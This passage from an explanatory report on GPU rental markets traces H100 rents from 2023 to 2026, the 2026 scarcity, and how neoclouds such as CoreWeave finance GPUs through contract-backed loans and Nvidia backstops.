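3. Average these costs across all chips, weighted by the number in use, to get a market cost of computing.
4. Multiply the market cost by the output of a particular chip to get the rent it can command.

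As customers install more of the newer, more efficient chips, the market cost falls, and so do the rents of older chips. For example, Patel and colleagues estimated that the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, had a unit cost 56% lower than the H100's for training and 75% lower for inference. If GB200s set the market cost and rented for $2.20 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 to be equally attractive. The article gives this difference as 65%, but $0.98 is 55% below $2.20. A 65% difference would put the H100 at $0.77.

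At $0.98 per GPU-hour, the owner in the worked example would lose 44 cents per GPU-hour even with every hour sold. The owner would lose more by switching the server off, because the loan payment is due either way and hosting costs only about 32 cents per GPU-hour. Owners therefore keep renting out old chips long after rents have dropped below full cost, which is why rents can fall so far.

The method depends on customers being able to get the newer chip. It also gives the H100's rent only relative to the rents of other chips. The $0.98 came from a GB200 rent of $2.20, so if GB200s rented for twice as much, the same calculation would put the H100 at $1.96.

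### H100 rents from 2023 to April 2026

The price of renting an H100 varies, so the table gives three series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per GPU-hour. The composite index combines a survey of contract prices with a weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, and it gives hyperscalers extra weight. The one-year range covers the middle half of the contract prices that SemiAnalysis collects from more than 100 market participants.

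| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
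| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

All three series fell through 2024 and most of 2025. The midpoint of the one-year range dropped from $2.80 in early 2024 to $2.00 at the end of that year and $1.70 in October 2025. On-demand prices fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which fits the drop the 2024 report mentioned. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that a separate index from the data company Silicon Data fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 the following June.

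The 2023 figures are harder to reconcile. Cheah recalls rents that started at about $4.70 and peaked above $8, far higher than SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts for the same year. Short rentals could well have cost that much, since the composite index averaged $6.62 in the second half of the year. But Cheah also reports long contracts at $4 or more, while Patel and Nishball saw deals at $2 to $3. Start-ups in a hurry may have paid much more than other customers.

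In October 2025, the midpoint of the on-demand range was $2.60 an hour, compared with $1.70 for a one-year contract. An owner renting on demand would have needed to keep its GPUs rented about 65% of the time to earn as much as from the contract. The higher on-demand price largely compensated owners for the risk that their servers would sit empty.

The forecasting method had done well until that October. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that their H100 forecasts from a year earlier had been accurate to within 2–3%. The $0.98 was an undated illustration, so a rent of $1.70 does not contradict it. But they had also predicted that prices would keep falling in the medium to long term, and by March 2026 the one-year rate had risen 38%, to $2.35.

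The composite index barely moved over the same months and did not show the rise, since posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

### Why scarcity stopped the fall

According to SemiAnalysis' April 2026 article, the industry generally expected H100 rents to fall. SemiAnalysis had expected this too. Demand changed first. Inference and the use of freely available models both grew quickly in late 2025. Use of AI agents surged in early 2026, and agents work through many steps, using far more computation than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter.

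New supply could not keep up with demand. Memory prices soared in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns no longer justified the cost. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Many customers who would have preferred Blackwell couldn't get it, and for some training jobs the H100 was still the best value. Existing renters also kept their GPUs. Some renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others signed for four more years. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out.

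Under these conditions, the cost of computing on the newest chip no longer determined the rent of an old one. Customers who could not get Blackwell GPUs would pay whatever the work was worth, and SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools were returning five to ten times their cost. The firm has an interest in this market because it helps AI labs find GPUs and arranges some of the deals, but the sold-out capacity supports its account.

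The method's reasoning about relative rents was more accurate than its forecast of the rents themselves. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives hourly rents for 7 September 2026 from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. The H100 rented for $3.28, up 22% in a month, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75. The H100's rent was therefore 49% of the B200's, close to the 45% in the March 2025 example. The comparison is only rough, because the B200 is not the same product as a GB200 rack, but it suggests that the forecast failed mainly because Blackwell became so expensive, since an old chip only has to be cheap relative to the new one.

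### Autumn 2026

Several measures rose further that autumn, though they can't be combined into one series. In September, Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero". An index of completed neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53. EconoTimes reports both prices in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) but warns against comparing them directly because they use different data and periods.

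Advertised prices had gone up. IntuitionLabs found that Runpod's H100 price rose from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October, and Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97.

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Cheah had just signed contracts to rent Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive.

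The short-term indexes show a much smaller change. On Ornn, the on-demand price of a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November the B200 rose to $9.52, the B300, a more expensive Blackwell chip, fell to $10.85, and the H100 rose 2.1% to $2.95. The reported 30–40% fall concerned multi-year contracts for the newest chips, so these figures don't contradict it. But no public index tracks those contracts, so the estimate of the fall comes from a few deals and people in the trade. None of the reports describes a fall in H100 rents. SemiAnalysis' public series for one-year H100 contracts stops in April, so there is no comparable contract price for November.

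Some of the causes may be temporary. Cailian Press (财联社) attributes part of the fall to a new American export order, which left chips in the United States that would otherwise have gone abroad. It also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which had reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

Weaker demand from AI companies' own customers would be more serious. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during the year while the price of AI tokens plunged. Usage surged, but spending slowed sharply, and an economist at the payments company Ramp found that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. This weakens SemiAnalysis' argument from the spring that AI tools were valuable enough to support much higher rents. An AI company that earns less per token cannot keep paying more per GPU-hour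 unless its chips produce more tokens.

The resale problem of 2024 may also be returning. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. Any that have already committed to the rent have the same reason to accept a low price as the companies that resold capacity in 2024.

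H100 owners have some protection if Blackwell rents fall, because H100s had become cheap to rent by comparison. In EconoTimes' late-November figures, an H100 rented for 31% of the price of a B200. If the 45% ratio from March 2025 is roughly right for the B200 too, B200 rents could fall by about 30% before H100 owners had to cut theirs to compete.

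## Borrowing to buy GPUs, and whether the business can last

Most neoclouds buy GPUs with borrowed money, and their loan payments stay the same even if rents fall. Patel and Nishball noted that in 2024 hyperscalers had the lowest borrowing costs and emerging neoclouds usually had the highest. The same cluster therefore cost an emerging neocloud more to own than it cost a hyperscaler.

In this ranking, the cost of capital depends on the company. By 2026, a neocloud's interest rate depended at least as much on who had agreed to rent its GPUs.

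### Lending against a contract

In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion to build capacity for a customer that had already signed a contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies the customer as Meta and values its contracts at $19 billion or more. The GPUs and the customer contract secure the loan.

The borrower is a separate CoreWeave subsidiary. If it defaults, the lenders can take its assets but have no claim on the rest of the company. According to CoreWeave, the subsidiary can draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment is running steadily, and the loan matures in March 2032. Moody's rated the loan A3, which made it the first GPU-backed loan of its kind with an investment-grade rating.

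CoreWeave has a much weaker credit rating than that. The lenders agreed to the loan because Meta has promised to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so they depend mainly on Meta's credit. As a result, CoreWeave pays about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of the loan. Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%, and CoreWeave's unsecured five-year bonds, which have no GPUs or customer contract behind them, yielded about 10%. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, interpret the 0.9 percentage points above Meta's rate as the price of the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver the project.

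Smaller neoclouds have borrowed on similar terms. The floating-rate part of CoreWeave's loan costs 2.25 points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that Nebius borrowed $775 million at 2.5 points above SOFR in July and that Lambda borrowed $926 million at 3 points above it in August. Lambda stressed in its announcement that it had an investment-grade customer. CoreWeave paid about 8.7 points above the benchmark in 2023. On $8.5 billion, the difference between that and its 2026 rate is roughly $550 million a year in interest.

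### How much a lender will advance

Lenders use two ratios to decide the size of a GPU loan. Loan-to-value is the loan divided by the value of the equipment, typically 70–80%. The debt service coverage ratio is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Lenders look for at least 1.3, and at that level cash could fall by 23% before the project missed a payment.

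The cheaper version of the 1,024-GPU cluster in the 2024 report cost $36.2 million. At a loan-to-value ratio of 75%, lenders would provide $27.2 million and the owner $9.1 million. Monthly loan payments over five years at 5.9% would be about $524,000. With hosting at the 2023 price, the cluster would have to earn $1.23 per GPU-hour at full utilisation to reach a coverage ratio of 1.3. At $1.02 it would only just cover hosting and the loan payments, and the owner would get nothing back on the $9.1 million.

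A higher interest rate quickly reduces this margin. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud keeps 14.8% of its revenue as profit before tax if it pays 5.62% for its funds, but 5.4% if it pays 10%. Most of its costs are fixed, so at the higher rate a drop in revenue of little more than 5% would wipe out the profit. Smaller neoclouds would probably pay more than 10% for unsecured loans.

### Getting started without a hyperscaler

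A new neocloud needs a customer, a lender and a data centre owner, and each wants the others to commit first. Lenders require a long contract with an investment-grade company or a guarantee from one. Customers want proof that the neocloud can pay deposits on the equipment. To raise that money from shareholders, the founders have to show they have a customer and a lender. Data centre owners want to see the same before they rent out space.

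This system works poorly for start-ups that rent GPUs. Many have cash from investors but no credit rating, and companies that run models for others often refuse to commit for longer than a year. Some neoclouds have responded by asking customers to pay upfront. In mid-2026, the few still offering one-year contracts sometimes demanded the whole rent in advance, which could be enough to buy the entire cluster. Wing puts the usual down payment for borrowers without a rating at 25–30%. On a four-year contract for 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 an hour each, worth about $117 million, that is $29 million to $35 million.

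Hyperscalers can't guarantee every loan either. Nishball and colleagues expect AI companies and data centre builders to have more than $7 trillion of debt outstanding by 2029, and argue that lending will stall if every loan needs a hyperscaler's guarantee. The forecast depends on their own estimates of chip shipments, and SemiAnalysis advises lenders in this market, but there is a limit to how much debt hyperscalers can guarantee even if the total turns out much smaller.

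### Nvidia's backstop

Nvidia began to offer guarantees of its own in 2026. In a typical backstop, which lasts six years, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at agreed prices if no one else will pay more. In return, it takes a share of any rent above those prices. The neocloud can rent to anyone for any period, including to start-ups on short contracts. Its lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit rating. Nvidia also gets more buyers for its chips, including companies that, unlike several hyperscalers, don't design competing chips.

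Nishball and colleagues give an example for the GB300, a Blackwell chip. In the first year, customers pay $6.75 per GPU-hour, Nvidia guarantees $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the excess. The neocloud's income is:

$3.68 + 60% × ($6.75 − $3.68) = $5.52

The table applies the same terms to lower rents.

| Market rent | Nvidia's share | Neocloud's income |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $1.23 | $5.52 |
| $5.00 | $0.53 | $4.47 |
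| $3.68 | $0 | $3.68 |
| $3.00 | None; Nvidia rents the GPUs | $3.68 |

The guaranteed price falls over time, averaging $2.36 across the six years in this example. If it fell by the same amount each year, it would be about $1.04 in the sixth year.

The article compares the deals by their internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly discount rate at which a project's future cash flows are worth the money put in. With the backstop and one-year rentals, the modelled IRR is 25.4%. At the same rents without the backstop it is 40.7%, because the neocloud keeps all the rent, but most neoclouds could not borrow enough to build the cluster without a guarantee. If rents collapse and the neocloud has to rent to Nvidia at the guaranteed prices, it can still pay its lenders, but the IRR is about zero or slightly negative, so the backstop protects the lenders but not the shareholders.

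The returns also depend on rents that start at $6.75 and decline at a rate SemiAnalysis chose. The first public deals suggest that the guaranteed prices, at least, are realistic. In June 2026, SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, announced a backstop worth $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 GB300s, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour over six years. Later that month, Firmus announced a much larger 360-megawatt project in Indonesia and expected $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, had already offered in 2025 to rent back unused GPUs from neoclouds.

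### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in April that CoreWeave had enlarged a sale of high-yield bonds (called junk bonds because of their low credit ratings) to meet heavy demand. In August, the company closed another GPU-backed loan, for $2.6 billion. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised the lenders, said the loan widened the range of customer contracts that borrowers could use for such financing.

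By October, investors were more cautious. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) describes a Wall Street debate over a huge Nvidia financing plan. Banks and investors seemed to think the chips were worth less than Nvidia did. Later that month, Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield bond market was effectively closed before the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A loan this short has to be replaced long before the GPUs have paid for themselves.

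CoreWeave's November results show the change more clearly. The company said it would not issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and was instead planning another loan tied to customer contracts, at an expected 7–7.5%. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, notes that this was about half the yield on its junk bonds, implying a bond yield of roughly 14–15%. In July, CoreWeave's five-year unsecured bonds had yielded about 10%. The comparison is rough because the bonds and contracts differ, but the cost of borrowing on CoreWeave's own credit seems to have risen much more than the cost of borrowing on its customers' credit.

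CoreWeave could still raise money in other ways. In the third quarter, it sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, more than twice its third-quarter revenue.

| CoreWeave | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
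|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Contracted future revenue at end of quarter | – | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026), which uses the company's regulatory filing. The others come from Dina, except the 2025 revenue, which is calculated from the reported 168% growth.

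Rents for many GPUs were rising in the same months. But a high rent in October 2026 mostly reflects how scarce GPUs are that month, while a lender needs the cluster to earn enough for five or six years. Existing contracts also fix the rent a neocloud charges, so CoreWeave gains little from a rising market until those contracts end. Its need for cash is growing much faster, and it planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its expected revenue.

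Tight credit can push rents up, because neoclouds that can't borrow build fewer clusters and customers then compete for the ones already running. In July, Nishball and colleagues had predicted that financing would become one of the main limits on the supply of computing power. But tight credit can also lower rents, since AI companies that pay more to borrow may rent less. This was one of the reasons given for the fall in multi-year Blackwell rents in November. Whichever way rents move, expensive credit favours neoclouds that already own GPUs over those that still have to buy them.

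### Can the business last?

In a Yahoo Finance interview reported by Catenaa, the short seller Jim Chanos said neoclouds were losing money and predicted that they would default on their debt if that did not change. CoreWeave did lose money in the third quarter, when its operating income of $207 million covered only about a quarter of its interest. Fast growth makes the losses look worse, because a neocloud pays for space, staff and part of its debt before a new cluster brings in full rent. But CoreWeave's interest was about the same share of revenue as a year earlier, even though revenue had almost tripled. To break even at that share, it would need an operating margin of about 23%, and it had less than 6%.

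CoreWeave's defenders point to the $132.5 billion that customers have contracted to pay, 2.8 times the company's debt of $46.9 billion. These contracts make a sudden loss of revenue unlikely as long as the customers can pay. But they don't guarantee a profit, because much of the money will go on power, staff and equipment that CoreWeave has yet to buy. If interest rates on its borrowing are higher than it expected when it signed the contracts, it can't pass the extra interest on to customers.

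Neoclouds' dependence on a few customers is hard to fix. Microsoft provided most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Meta has since become another very large customer. A neocloud could reduce this dependence by renting to many small companies, but it would lose access to the cheapest loans, which depend on one customer with excellent credit. Nvidia's backstop is meant to solve this problem, but the neocloud gives up part of the rent in return.

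The largest customers can also become competitors. In July, shares of CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply on headlines that Meta might start renting out GPUs itself. In *Meta Compute*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) rejected both the idea that Meta would become a competitor and the fear of overcapacity behind it, noting that Meta had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of capacity in six months. Those contracts are good evidence that Meta needed more capacity in July, but much weaker evidence that it will renew them in the 2030s.

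The argument over how long chips last has shifted in the defenders' favour. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune (2026) reported. Intrator has an interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis' price data support his claim. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* cites the rise in SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 rents to argue against predictions of a glut. If the H100s that customers renewed for four more years in 2026 went into service in 2023, they will have been rented out for about seven years, two more than Cheah assumed in 2024. Customers renewed during a severe shortage, though, and owners of Blackwell chips can't count on another shortage.

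Measured AI's use of SemiAnalysis' work in this dispute is documented. SemiAnalysis also says that its consulting clients have provided tens of billions of dollars to neoclouds and that it used its cost model to check their assumptions. That would be a more direct influence on lending, but the only evidence is SemiAnalysis' own account.

Even if the chips last, a lender may struggle to get its money back from them. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion debt facility for Elon Musk's company xAI. The lenders can take over xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they have recovered the loan, but they would then have to run it. About 9% of data centre GPUs fail each year, and the cluster's value depends partly on engineers who may leave when the company defaults. A lender to a neocloud faces the same problem, so it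 has good reason to care more about the customer's contract than about the resale price of the chips.

The contracts and guarantees could still fail together. Friedman, in *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem*, compares Google's guarantees for Fluidstack to those of the bond insurers ruined by the 2008 financial crisis. A fall in demand for AI would hit every neocloud at once, so all the guarantees would come due at the same time. Friedman thinks Google can pay, but worries that no one outside the company knows how much it has promised. The comparison exaggerates the danger for Google, which has large profits from other businesses. It fits Nvidia better, because if rents fell below the guaranteed prices, Nvidia would have to pay for unwanted GPUs just as neoclouds stopped buying new ones.
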